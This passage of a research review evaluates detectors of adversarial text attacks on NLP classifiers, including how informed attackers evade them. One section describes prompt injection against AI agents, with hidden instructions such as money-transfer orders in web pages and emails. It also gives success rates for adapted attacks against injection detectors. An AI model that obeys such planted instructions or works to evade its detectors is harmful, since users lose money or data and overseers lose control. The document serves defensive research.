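Some trained detectors have lower reported rates. *Alert-ME* (2023) gives false positive rates of 0.6% to 5% for its chosen detector, which missed 3.6% to 13.6% of adversarial texts. If one text in 100 were an attack, the best of these figures together would give a precision of 62%, and the worst 15%. However, these ranges can't cover every test. The paper also reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of adversarial and clean texts judged correctly) of 86.4% for RoBERTa on AG News, but error rates within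 the stated ranges would put it at 90.7% or higher.

*The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) trains a detector together with the classifier and reports a false positive rate of about 2% on clean texts. That rate would produce 198 false alarms in the example, so even if the detector caught every adversarial text, only a third of its alarms would be correct.

AUC does not reliably show these differences. Colombo and colleagues found almost the same average AUC for both versions of Mahalanobis distance with RoBERTa, but to catch 90% of attacks, one version had to flag 44% of clean texts and the other 32%. They also found that LAROUSSE with RoBERTa made wrong decisions on an average of 17.9% of texts even at the single threshold that minimized errors, and they point out that the classifiers themselves mislabel fewer than 10% of texts. If one text in 100 were an attack, a defender who never raised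 an alarm would be wrong 1% of the time.

A limit on false alarms is only useful if it holds for new texts. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, found that neural detectors at common threshold settings flagged at least 1% of human texts and often more than 10%. It concludes that before using a detector, a defender must set its threshold on human texts from the same domain. The same should apply to detectors of adversarial text, since a threshold that suits film reviews may not suit customer complaints.

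A strict limit on false alarms also requires many clean texts. Mozes and colleagues set FGWS's thresholds with 1,000 IMDb reviews and 872 SST-2 texts. A 1% limit allows ten false alarms among the 1,000 reviews, so few that the true rate might be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.5%. With a 0.1% limit, the threshold would depend on a single review.

Papers also sometimes define these rates differently. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) uses "false positive rate" for the share of flagged texts that are clean, and reports averages of 26% and 21% for two types of classifier. If half the test set were adversarial and the detector caught 90% of attacks, a rate of 26% by this definition would mean it flagged 32% of clean texts.

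A calculation confirms that Yoo and colleagues use the true positive rate in its usual sense, although they word it like precision. For TextFooler on IMDb, RDE has a true positive rate of 96.6% and an F1 of 93.5% at 10% false positives. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, the usual definition gives

F1 = 2 × 0.966 / (2 × 0.966 + 0.1 + 0.034) = 93.5%.

If 96.6% were the precision, ten false alarms among 100 clean texts would have to come with 284 correct alarms among 100 adversarial ones.

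### How researchers build the test sets

Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to assemble a test set. In the first, researchers draw two separate samples of texts. They attack one sample and keep the successful results as adversarial texts, and they use the other as the clean texts. In the second, they draw only one sample, so the clean texts include the original of every adversarial text. Yoo and colleagues say that earlier work on text had used only the second method.

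With separate samples, researchers can choose the proportion of adversarial texts, and Yoo and colleagues aimed for about half. In the paired design, the proportion depends on how often the attack succeeds. The TF-adjusted attack flipped the label of only 5% of AG News items, which leaves about 21 clean texts for each adversarial one. For this attack on BERT, RDE's F1 was 95.4% with separate samples and 47.4% with the paired design, although its true positive rate fell only from 98.2% to 96.6%. The lower F1 implies that about 31% of the texts RDE flagged were adversarial.

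The change in proportions accounts for nearly all of that fall. RDE's AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportions, differed by less than one point between the designs in all 22 comparisons. Pairing may matter more for WDR, which seemed to flag many more clean texts when they were the originals of BAE's successful attacks.

Neither design includes failed attacks. BAE fooled BERT on 14% of AG News items, so an attacker who sent all of BAE's altered texts untested would send about six failures for each success. The failures are by definition not adversarial, so flagging one counts as a false alarm. Yoo and colleagues argue that failed attacks can still distort what a company learns from its customers' reviews.

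In a preliminary test that counted failed attacks as adversarial, RDE's AUC dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted, but RDE still beat the plain Gaussian in most cases. The researchers warn that a detector may miss failed attacks because they hardly differ from the clean text, so these misses don't show that the attack is clever.

An attacker who tests altered texts on the live system has to submit many of them. In these experiments, TextFooler needed an average of 558 queries for each IMDb review, and PWWS needed 1,681. At that rate, 100 TextFooler attacks would add about 55,800 altered drafts to the 9,900 clean texts in the example, so attacks would no longer be rare, at least while the attacker was searching. The detectors would not necessarily catch these drafts, most of which would not yet have changed the label, but a defender might notice hundreds of nearly identical reviews without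 any of the methods described here. An attacker can avoid this by searching on a copy of the classifier or a similar one, but more of the attacks will then fail.

### Short texts

The best-known results come from fairly long texts. RDE's true positive rate against PWWS with BERT is 87.8% on IMDb, where the median review has 161 words, but 54.3% on SST-2, where the median text has 16. Against BAE, the rate falls from 93.8% on IMDb to 48.0% on SST-2. If one text in 100 is an attack, a true positive rate of 54.3% at a 10% false positive rate means that about 5% of flagged texts would be attacks.

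A short text provides less evidence. If words vary independently, an average over 16 words varies about three times as much as an average over 161. The label of a clean short text may also depend on a single word, much as the label of an attacked text does. Neither explanation fully fits RDE, which doesn't average over words or remove any. Yoo and colleagues say only that the shorter sentences may be responsible.

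Length can't be the whole explanation. AG News items have a median of 44 words, yet RDE caught 88.7% of the adversarial texts that PWWS generated from them, slightly more than on IMDb. A news item may contain several words that reveal its topic, whereas a fragment of a film review can have just one that reveals its sentiment. Cutting IMDb reviews to 16 words before attacking them would help separate the effect of length from that of the dataset.

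The type of attack also matters more on short texts. When LAROUSSE was set to catch 90% of attacks on SST-2, it flagged under 10% of clean texts for the TF-adjusted attack but over 70% for an attack that imitates typing errors. Text messages and online comments are often closer in length to SST-2 than to IMDb, and they contain many genuine typing errors.

### Which clean texts raise false alarms

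A detector with an overall false positive rate of 10% could pose the same small risk to every writer, or it could repeatedly flag certain kinds of writing. An example from Mozes and colleagues suggests how the second could happen. In a clean IMDb review, a fan praised a DVD by "the greatest rock trio ever" and was disappointed that the band had cancelled a concert in Munich. FGWS replaced "wholeheartedly" with "disagree", "munich" with "germany" and "playback" with "editing", among other changes. RoBERTa's label went from positive with 99.4% confidence to negative with 50.1%, so FGWS flagged the review.

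A detector that replaces rare words will make more edits to texts with many place names, technical terms or less common adverbs, because these are all rare in the training data. Dialect words would probably have the same effect. *The Best Defense is Attack* attributes its detector's success to disruptions "such as grammar errors and word misuse". Language learners also make such errors, so non-native writing could cause trouble too.

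These are reasons to expect uneven false alarms, but the papers on FGWS, RDE and RTD-Guard do not give separate false positive rates for texts with many names, technical vocabulary, dialect or non-native writing. Measuring those rates would require only clean texts from different groups of writers, without any attacks.

Uneven rates would also weaken the case for discarding flagged reviews. Losing a random tenth of its reviews wouldn't change a company's average rating much, but if the lost reviews came mostly from one group of customers, the rest would misrepresent what customers think.

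### Access and running time

A detector also has to work with whatever access the defender has to the classifier. The table shows each detector's main requirements and the time *RTD-Guard* measured for it to process 2,444 AG News texts on one graphics card. The BERT classifier alone took 8.9 seconds.

| Detector | Main requirements | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | Confidence scores from two calls to the classifier; an ELECTRA model | 35.3 s |
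| Plain Gaussian | Internal representations; clean training texts | 40.6 s |
| RDE | Internal representations; clean training texts | 63.9 s |
| FGWS | Confidence scores from two calls; word counts; some attacked texts for tuning | 78.3 s |
| GPT-2 perplexity | A separate language model; no access to the classifier | 123.1 s |
| GradMask | Gradients from inside the classifier; two calls | 168.3 s |
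| WDR | Logits from about one call per word; attacked texts for training | 384.1 s |

WDR took 43 times as long as the classifier alone, as expected for a method that makes a separate call for each word of a 44-word item. At these speeds, a million such items would take WDR about 44 hours and RTD-Guard about four. The gap would widen for long reviews, or for a large language model billed per call.

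The times for RDE and the plain Gaussian are harder to explain, because both use a representation that the classifier computes anyway. These times may include fitting the detector, which is done only once. RDE took 23.3 seconds longer than the plain Gaussian, close to the roughly 25 seconds that Yoo and colleagues report for fitting it. If fitting is included, RDE would be much faster in continuous use than its time in the table, and RTD-Guard could lose its speed advantage for a defender who runs the classifier in-house. RTD-Guard would still have the advantage when the classifier's internals are private.

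### Evidence from deployed spam filters

Tests of working spam filters show how much conditions can differ from those in a benchmark. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested three messaging apps, three online filtering services and several public spam models. They sent real text messages to phones running the apps on default settings and checked by hand which messages each app flagged. They also confirmed that their alterations to the text survived delivery over the phone network.

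Published SMS classifiers often catch more than 99% of spam and wrongly flag less than 1% of other messages. Every system in these tests missed more than 5% of spam, and altered messages could evade all of them. The tests used different messages from the earlier studies, so the comparison is inexact. These systems also detect spam rather than attacks, so the results don't show how FGWS or RTD-Guard would perform on a phone. Still, they are a reason to distrust benchmark figures until someone has repeated the measurement on live messages.

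The online services also provide less information than most detectors need. One returns only a label, while the others return whole-number scores from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 6. *RTD-Guard* presents its method as suitable for commercial services whose internals are private, but the method needs to measure a change in confidence of about 0.3, which is less than two steps on the 0-to-6 scale. If a service returned only a label, the method could detect a change only when masking altered that label.

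A working filter can use evidence that the benchmarks leave out. Mobile operators check for forged sender details, unusual volumes and similar messages sent in bulk. Salman and colleagues used a new SIM card to exclude these signals and test content filtering alone. The signals could reduce the problem of rare attacks by picking out messages that are more likely to be adversarial. If one in five of those messages were adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 10% would be right in 71% of its alarms instead of 9%, provided that it worked equally well on them.

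## Do the differences persist when the attacker knows about the detector?

Most of the attacks described so far were not designed to evade a detector. An informed attacker knows a detector is in use and adjusts the attack to evade it. In an early test on images, such attackers got past all ten detectors. There is less evidence for text. Informed attackers weaken RDE, the density-based detector, but evading detection may also make their attacks fail more often or produce clumsier wording.

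### Ten image detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against up to three attackers. The first does not know the detector exists. The second knows everything about it, including its trained parameters. The third knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

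Six of the ten detectors did much worse even against the unaware attacker than their developers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. The fully informed attacker defeated all ten. The table gives some of the results, including the average distance between the original and altered images, which measures how much the attacker had to change them.

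| Detector and images | Caught when the attacker is unaware | Distance with no detector | Distance needed by a fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional class for adversarial inputs, digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Density of representations, digits | most (no figure given) | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Random switching-off of units, digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Second network reading the hidden layers, photographs | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.17 | 0.23 |

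The detector in the first row, from Grosse and colleagues, caught almost every ordinary attack on images of digits, but the informed attacker succeeded every time by changing the images about 10% more. An attacker who knew only the detector's design succeeded 98% of the time.

The density detector is the most similar to RDE, since both estimate how densely clean training examples surround an input's representation in the last hidden layer. It failed on photographs even when the attacker didn't know about it, because 80% of the adversarial images lay in denser regions than their originals. On digits, evading it took changes large enough for people to start noticing. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, evaded it just as easily.

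ADDMU measures model uncertainty in text classifiers in the same way, by randomly switching off units. Carlini and Wagner considered the image detector that uses this method the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, because it forced the attacker to change photographs about five times as much, though still too little for anyone to see. Their first informed attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. A better attack then succeeded 98% of the time, so a detector that survives one informed attack may have done so only because the attack was weak.

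One reported difference between adversarial and clean images was a quirk of the dataset. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial images of digits differ from clean ones mainly in the principal components with the least variance. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the images' borders, which are almost always black in the clean images and slightly lighter in the adversarial ones. An attacker could avoid the difference by leaving the border unchanged, and it did not appear in photographs. The two concluded that nobody had yet found a property that inherently separates adversarial images from ordinary ones.

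### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly if the detector has to withstand every attack of a given size. Researchers often turn to detection because correct classification is so difficult and they expect detection to be easier.

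Let *g* be a classifier with a detector attached, so that it either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on a clean input *x* at distance ε if it labels *x* correctly and, for every input within ε of *x*, either gives the same correct label or rejects the input. Tramèr uses *g* to build a classifier *h* that never rejects anything. Given an input *z*, it works as follows:

1. If *g* labels *z*, *h* returns that label.
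2. If *g* rejects *z*, *h* searches all inputs within ε/2 of *z* for one that *g* accepts, and returns the label of that input.

Suppose an attacker has moved *x* to *z*, a distance of at most ε/2. If *g* accepts *z*, it gives the correct label, because *z* is within ε of *x*. If *g* rejects *z*, the search is bound to find something, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *z* and *g* accepts it. The search may find a different input *x′* instead, but then

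distance from *x* to *x′* ≤ distance from *x* to *z* + distance from *z* to *x′* ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so *g* labels *x′* correctly too. A detector that is robust at distance ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust at half that distance. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search would take far too long for images, so *h* is not a practical classifier, but it does provide a check on published claims. One detector of adversarial photographs was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies that a slow classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 30% at that distance. For 12 of the 14 image detectors he examined, the claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed.

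This does not prove the claims false, since a slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr thinks that unlikely, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by training data rather than computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. His simpler explanation for most of the implausible results is that the researchers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks and treated the results as if they held for all attacks.

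### Does the proof apply to text?

Tramèr tested only images, but his theorem holds for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of replaced words is such a measure, so a detector that withstands any four replacements in a text would yield a classifier that withstands any two.

Someone could even build the slow classifier for small numbers of replacements. If each word of a 161-word review has eight possible replacements, about 826,000 versions differ from the original in at most two words. Classifying them all would take about 50 minutes at the speed *RTD-Guard* measured for BERT on shorter news items. If up to five words could differ, there would be roughly 28 trillion versions.

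But the number of words changed is a poor measure of whether a change is harmless. "This film is good" and "This film is bad" are both ordinary sentences, and they differ by one word but have different correct labels. A detector robust to every one-word change to the first sentence would have to reject or mislabel the second. Tramèr found a similar problem in a claim about digit images, where the permitted distance was larger than the average distance from an image of one digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

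Attacks on text avoid this by restricting replacements to near-synonyms, but this restriction breaks the triangle inequality because a synonym of a synonym can mean something else. "Odoriferous" may count as a synonym of "sweet" and "smelly" as a synonym of "odoriferous", but calling a comedy "smelly" does not mean the same as calling it "sweet". The search in the proof starts from the altered text and changes it again, so it could reach a text that the attack's rules would not allow from the original. A guarantee against permitted attacks does not cover that text. TextFooler drifts in the same way when it compares each new version with the previous one instead of with the original.

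A limit on the angle between the sentence vectors of the original and altered texts would meet the theorem's conditions. A detector that withstood all changes of up to 30 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.87) would yield a classifier that withstood changes of up to 15 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.97). But two texts with similar vectors can have opposite labels.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. That proof relies on a point halfway between the original and the altered input. Such a point may not exist for text, since no text lies halfway between two that differ by a single word.

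The theorem is therefore more useful for text as a warning than as a proof. In Yoo and colleagues' test of TextFooler on IMDb, RDE missed 3.4% of the adversarial texts and flagged 10% of clean ones, and BERT mislabelled 8.1% of clean reviews. Tramèr's formula subtracts these three error rates from 100%, which gives the combined system a robust accuracy of at least 78.5%. Without a detector, BERT classified only 0.6% of the reviews correctly after TextFooler's attack. The 78.5% would be remarkable if it held for every attack within TextFooler's limits, but it comes from a single attack that was not designed to evade the detector.

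### Limiting attacks to equally common words

FGWS detects attacks by undoing substitutions that introduce rare words, so an attacker who knows this could avoid rare words. Mozes and colleagues tested a version of this in preliminary experiments by limiting attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words. The attacks became substantially weaker, which they attribute to the smaller choice of replacements.

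The paper gives no success rates and doesn't report whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still worked. Those attacks might be few but almost undetectable. The experiment is evidence that avoiding rare words makes it harder for an attacker to succeed, but it doesn't show how much harder.

It probably also overstates how much evading detection hinders an attacker, because an attacker can avoid FGWS without matching frequencies. Any word above the detector's frequency threshold is safe, even if it is much rarer than the original. An attacker who knew the threshold would have many more words to choose from than Mozes and colleagues allowed.

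BERT-Attack's high success rate shows that common words can be enough to fool a classifier. But crowd workers in Hauser and colleagues' study thought few of its word swaps preserved the meaning, so an attacker who had to preserve meaning and avoid rare words might succeed much less often.

### RDE against informed attackers

Yoo and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that RDE relies on the classifier's representations but lacks full access to the model's parameters. The attacker continues past the decision boundary, as in the far-boundary examples, until the classifier is at least 90% confident in the wrong label. The table gives the AUC on IMDb for ordinary attacks, then for informed ones.

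| Detector | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, RoBERTa | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 76.9% → 79.0% | 78.4% → 84.4% | 71.7% → 73.7% | 76.1% → 81.7% |
| FGWS | 87.1% → 87.9% | 88.0% → 90.5% | 90.8% → 92.2% | 93.6% → 95.3% |
| Plain Gaussian | 94.5% → 93.0% | 94.0% → 90.4% | 92.4% → 90.7% | 93.3% → 90.1% |
| RDE | 97.7% → 94.7% | 98.6% → 92.9% | 95.2% → 92.4% | 97.2% → 92.0% |

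RDE's AUC fell by 3 to 6 points. The paper gives the second drop as 5.0 points, but the drop calculated from its figures is 5.7. Detection by FGWS and perplexity improved, presumably because moving a text further past the classifier's decision boundary takes more word substitutions or more unusual ones. Against PWWS attacks on RoBERTa, FGWS overtook RDE.

RDE's AUC stayed above 90% for PWWS on RoBERTa, but the share of pairs in which it ranked a clean text as more suspicious than an adversarial one rose from 2.8% to 8.0%. Yoo and colleagues don't report how many informed attacks RDE caught at a fixed false positive rate. The ADDMU experiments, which used the same 90% confidence rule on most datasets, suggest that the loss could be much larger by that measure, although they did not include IMDb.

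To counter the informed attacker, Yoo and colleagues retrained the classifier to be as uncertain as possible about adversarial texts, which should push those texts' representations back towards the decision boundary and away from the clean ones. They used only five small training steps and 80 adversarial texts from ordinary attacks. RDE's AUC against the informed attacker rose to between 94.2% and 95.6%, recovering about 30% to 65% of what it had lost. RoBERTa's accuracy on its original task barely changed.

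The retrained version of RDE needs adversarial texts, so it loses the original's main practical advantage. The researchers also don't describe a new attack on the retrained classifier, so the attacker appears to have had no chance to adapt to it, and a defense tested this way tends to look successful.

Yoo and colleagues say that an attacker who knows everything, including the parameters, could easily evade RDE. They approximated this attacker with attacks that continue until the classifier is at least 99% confident in the wrong label. The resulting texts evaded RDE, but they had more grammatical errors and higher perplexity, and they resembled the original less. The researchers argue that people or other kinds of detectors would notice these texts.

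They measured the loss of quality with software rather than human judges. Their attacker also never used RDE's score. An attacker who did could search for texts that get past RDE without making the classifier nearly certain, and might find less damaged ones. The measured loss is therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate the loss needed to evade RDE.

At least at the 90% level, the disadvantage to the attacker seems small. TextFooler needed an average of 786 queries per text against RoBERTa, up from 625. In the ADDMU experiments on SST-2, its success rate and the human ratings of how well it preserved meaning hardly changed.

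### Does a score without gradients protect the detector?

Colombo and colleagues present LAROUSSE as secure against gradient-based attacks by someone who knows about the detector, because its score is not differentiable. Such an attack uses the slope of a score to find the small change to the input that would move the score fastest in the desired direction. LAROUSSE's score depends only on which side of each random cut a text lies, so it stays the same until the text crosses a cut and then jumps, which gives the attack no useful slope to follow.

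But many attacks on text don't use gradients. TextFooler, PWWS and BAE work by trying out words and checking the classifier's output, and the attacks in Colombo and colleagues' benchmark needed about 800 tries per text on average. If an attacker of this kind could also see LAROUSSE's score, the jumps in that score would hardly matter. With 10,000 cuts, crossing one changes the score by at most 0.0001, so the attacker could still tell which of two candidate words makes a text look more ordinary.

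The property may help against attacks such as HotFlip, which use gradients to choose words. But the attacker can still use the classifier's gradients to find a text that it mislabels, then test that text on the detector. Colombo and colleagues' main experiments do not include an attacker who knows about LAROUSSE, so the claim of protection is based on the mathematical form of the score.

The information the service reveals probably matters more. An attacker who sees the exact score after every try learns much more than one who sees only whether the service accepted the text, whether or not the score is differentiable. Limiting the number of tries would also hinder a program that needs hundreds of them.

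### Static and informed attacks on newer detectors

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, August 2026) tested defences on a related task, protecting AI agents that read web pages, emails and other outside material. An attacker hides an instruction in the material, such as an order to transfer money, and a detector tries to find it before the agent reads it. These texts differ from adversarial examples such as a review altered to make a classifier mislabel it, but detectors of both face attackers who reword a text to get past them.

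The informed attacker in this test does not know the detector's design or threshold, but can repeatedly try texts on the protected agent. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Detector | Fixed attack | Attack adapted to the protected agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 56.1% | 49.7% |
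| PromptLocate | 43.8% | 21.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| ProtectAI | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| CAD (the researchers' own) | 0.0% | 8.0% |

PIGuard and CAD both stopped every fixed attack, the kind used in conventional tests, but the adapted attack succeeded more than three times as often against PIGuard as against CAD. CAD evaluates each sentence in light of the user's request and the surrounding text, which the researchers believe makes it harder to fool by paraphrasing.

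The adapted attack succeeded less often than the fixed one against PromptGuard 2, against PromptLocate, and when there was no detector. A real attacker could choose whichever works better, so a defender should look at the higher of the two figures in each row. For PromptLocate, that means 43.8% of attacks get through. Its apparent improvement against informed attackers is due to the weakness of the adapted attack.

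### Is a difference that attackers can avoid still useful?

On a strict view, the differences don't persist, because an attacker who knows about the detector can choose text that lacks them. Someone has to work out the evasion only once, and then a program can repeat it for everyone. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a detector show that attackers who know about it cannot evade it.

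The more lenient view is that a detector is of some use if evading it makes attacks fail more often or read less naturally. Carlini and Wagner's results offer some support, since evading the density detector on digits took visible changes. Attackers on text may have fewer options than attackers on images, because every change is visible and they choose from a limited list of words, which shrinks with each added restriction.

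A detection rate alone is not enough to decide which view is right. Suppose an attack fools an unprotected classifier on 900 of 1,000 texts, and a detector catches 90% of these, so 90 get through. An informed attacker avoids the detector by accepting stricter limits, which let it fool the classifier on only 200 texts, and the detector catches 10% of these. The detection rate falls from 90% to 10%, but 180 attacks get through, compared with 900 without a detector. If people found half of the 180 unnatural or labelled them differently from the original texts, the informed attacker would be left with 90 successes, the same as the unaware one.

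The existing experiments on text each measure part of this. Mozes and colleagues measured how often restricted attacks succeed, but not how many of them FGWS then catches. Yoo and colleagues measured how many attacks RDE catches, but not how often those attacks succeed. The ADDMU experiments come closest to measuring both, and they also include human judgements. They favour the strict view of RDE, because the attacks that weakened it succeeded almost as often and changed the meaning little more than before. The question remains open for word frequency.

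A decisive test would attack the same clean texts with and without the detector, at several levels of attacker knowledge, and give each attacker the same number of queries. It would measure the share of all attempted texts that fool the classifier, pass the detector and, according to human judges, keep their original label and read naturally. The detector's threshold should allow few false alarms; Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting results at a 1% false positive rate. If the informed attacker succeeds about as often as an attacker on the unprotected classifier, the strict view is right about that detector. If the success rate stays far lower even after other researchers have tried to improve the attack, the detector is useful although it can be evaded.

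The same test could show whether combining detectors helps. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining different scores because GPT-2's score did as well as LAROUSSE on some attacks. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, the attacks that weakened RDE became easier to catch with FGWS and perplexity, so an attacker who avoids one detector may be caught by another. But those attacks were designed to avoid only RDE. An attacker who knew about all three detectors could also choose common words that keep the text fluent.

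Whether that attacker would still succeed depends on how much the restrictions overlap. Suppose a word has 50 possible replacements, each with an independent 5% chance of flipping the label. The chance that at least one works is 92%. If a detector rules out four fifths of the replacements, ten remain and the chance falls to 40%. A second detector that independently rules out four fifths of those leaves two, and the chance falls to 10%. If the second detector instead rules out the same words as the first, the chance stays at 40%.

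Combining detectors also adds false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 10% of clean texts independently will together flag 19%, and to keep the total at 10%, each could flag only about 5%. A fair test would therefore give the combination the same total false positive rate as the best single detector. For images, a 2017 paper that Tramèr cites, *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, is a discouraging precedent. An attack on FGWS and RDE together could begin to show whether the same holds for text, where each restriction removes whole words from a short list.

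## Can the differences be used to correct predictions and train sturdier classifiers?

A detector gives a defender reason to distrust a label, but not always a better label. DISP and FGWS can provide both because they replace suspicious words, and the classifier can then label the edited text. Mozes and colleagues measured how often this new label is correct when the classifier is RoBERTa. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts.

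| Dataset and attack | No edits | After DISP | After FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random | 87.3% | 89.2% | 91.0% |
| IMDb, prioritized | 41.5% | 81.0% | 85.9% |
| IMDb, genetic | 47.7% | 74.1% | 80.6% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 41.0% | 68.7% | 75.4% |
| SST-2, random | 87.2% | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| SST-2, prioritized | 68.9% | 80.8% | 84.8% |
| SST-2, genetic | 40.8% | 60.1% | 61.7% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4% | 71.0% | 78.2% |

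On clean texts, RoBERTa is 93.4% accurate on IMDb and 94.9% on SST-2. PWWS lowered its accuracy on IMDb by about 52 points, of which FGWS restored 34 and DISP 28. On SST-2, the genetic attack lowered accuracy by 54 points, and FGWS restored only 21 and DISP 19. All the attacks finished before the edits began, so none could select words that would survive editing.

Much of FGWS's success comes from choosing common replacements. When PWWS attacked a CNN on IMDb, accuracy fell to 10.2%. FGWS raised it to 70.2%, while naive word substitution, which replaces only unseen words and picks the replacements at random, raised it to 27.4%.

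Editing can also spoil clean texts. FGWS lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on them by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 points on SST-2. If π is the share of incoming texts that somebody has attacked, editing every text pays when

π × gain on attacked texts > (1 − π) × loss on clean texts.

Against PWWS, the gain is 34.4 points on IMDb and 20.8 on SST-2. Editing every text is therefore worthwhile if attacks make up more than about 0.6% of texts on IMDb or 8% on SST-2. Editing only the texts that FGWS flags would probably make little difference. RoBERTa is usually confident, so an edit that changes its label also tends to lower its confidence enough for FGWS to flag the text.

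### Correct or discard?

On a task with two labels, if we knew for certain that a text was adversarial, we could correct the classifier's prediction by switching to the other label, since an adversarial text is by definition one the classifier gets wrong. But detectors make mistakes. In the earlier example with one attack in 100 texts, reversing every flagged label would make about ten correct labels wrong for each wrong label it fixed.

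Editing a text and classifying it again does much less harm than discarding it. On clean SST-2 texts, FGWS's edits lower accuracy by only 1.8 points, whereas discarding every text it flags would remove 11.4% of the clean texts.

A company that mines reviews is still better off discarding manipulated ones than correcting them, because correction would put them back into its statistics, possibly under the wrong label. After the genetic attack on SST-2, RoBERTa mislabelled 38% of the attacked texts that FGWS had edited. A forum that screens posts for abuse, however, has to publish or remove each one, so it needs a corrected label or a human moderator.

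### Training on the words that attacks prefer

A defender can also use a measured difference before any attack arrives. Hauser and colleagues found that attacks tend to choose replacements that are only loosely similar to the original words, and they built this tendency into a classifier's training data. For each batch of training texts, their program takes these steps:

1. It uses gradients to find the 40% of words that most affect the classifier's output, leaving out very common words.
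2. For each of these words *w*, it collects all words with a cosine similarity to *w* above 0.5, using vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together.
3. It picks a replacement *v* with a probability proportional to 1 − similarity(*w*, *v*).
4. It trains the classifier on both the original and the altered batch.

For instance, if a word had two candidates with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the program would pick the less similar one 80% of the time.

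When the classifier is in use, a vote adds further protection. The program makes eight copies of each incoming text, replaces a random 40% of the words in each with near-synonyms and adds up the logits. RS&V works in much the same way, but Hauser and colleagues use the label with the highest total as the final answer instead of as a test for attacks. They tried both measures on BERT:

| Defence | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, TextFooler's success | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, TextFooler's success |
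|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Altered training texts | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Vote | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |
| Both | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |

Without the new training, the vote still reverses most attacks, but it lowers clean accuracy on AG News by almost seven points. The training mainly helps the classifier handle the clumsy copies that the vote produces.

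The 52.4% and the 3.9% come from different kinds of test. The 52.4% is TextFooler's success rate in a new attack on the retrained classifier, which it could query. The 3.9% measures only how well the vote corrects texts made to fool another classifier, because Hauser and colleagues applied the vote to finished adversarial texts and did not rerun the attack against the complete system. They acknowledge that a real attacker would query the vote too, but they expect that such an attack would still be difficult because random answers would make the search for effective words less reliable.

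The experiments also do not isolate the effect of preferring dissimilar words. Isolating it would require training a classifier on near-synonyms picked with equal probability and attacking it in the same way.

### Randomizing only the suspicious texts

Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, combine detection, correction and training in a system called ADFAR. A single BERT model has two outputs, one for the text's label and one for whether the text is adversarial. If the model classifies the text as clean, the system keeps the predicted label. Otherwise, it randomly rewrites the text and classifies it again.

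The rewriting selects the rare words in the text, then selects other words at random until it has 30% of the total. For each selected word, it looks up the 20 closest synonyms, keeps the ten most common and replaces the word with one of those at random. FGWS always uses the most common candidate, which makes its edits predictable.

To train the model, Bao and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training set and combined the attacked texts with the originals. They then added a rewritten copy of everything, so that the classifier would also learn from texts like those it sees after rewriting. Adding one part at a time shows what each contributes on SST-2 and MR, a dataset of short film reviews, when TextFooler attacks:

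| System | MR, clean | MR, attacked | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 16.9% | 93.1% | 39.8% |
| With attacked texts in training | 85.6% | 34.6% | 92.6% | 48.8% |
| With every text rewritten | 85.0% | 72.8% | 90.6% | 82.6% |
| With only flagged texts rewritten | 86.6% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 73.8% |

Random rewriting provides most of the protection. The detector lowers accuracy under attack by seven to nine points because it misses some adversarial texts, but it regains about 1.6 points on clean ones. By the same calculation as for FGWS, it improves overall accuracy if attacks make up less than about a sixth of the texts on SST-2, or a fifth on MR. Most services probably receive a smaller share of attacks than that, so the detector is useful here.

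On its own, the detector would raise too many false alarms. In a test on 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts from each dataset, its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 9% of clean MR texts and 12% of clean SST-2 texts. A false alarm does little harm in this system because it only leads to a second classification.

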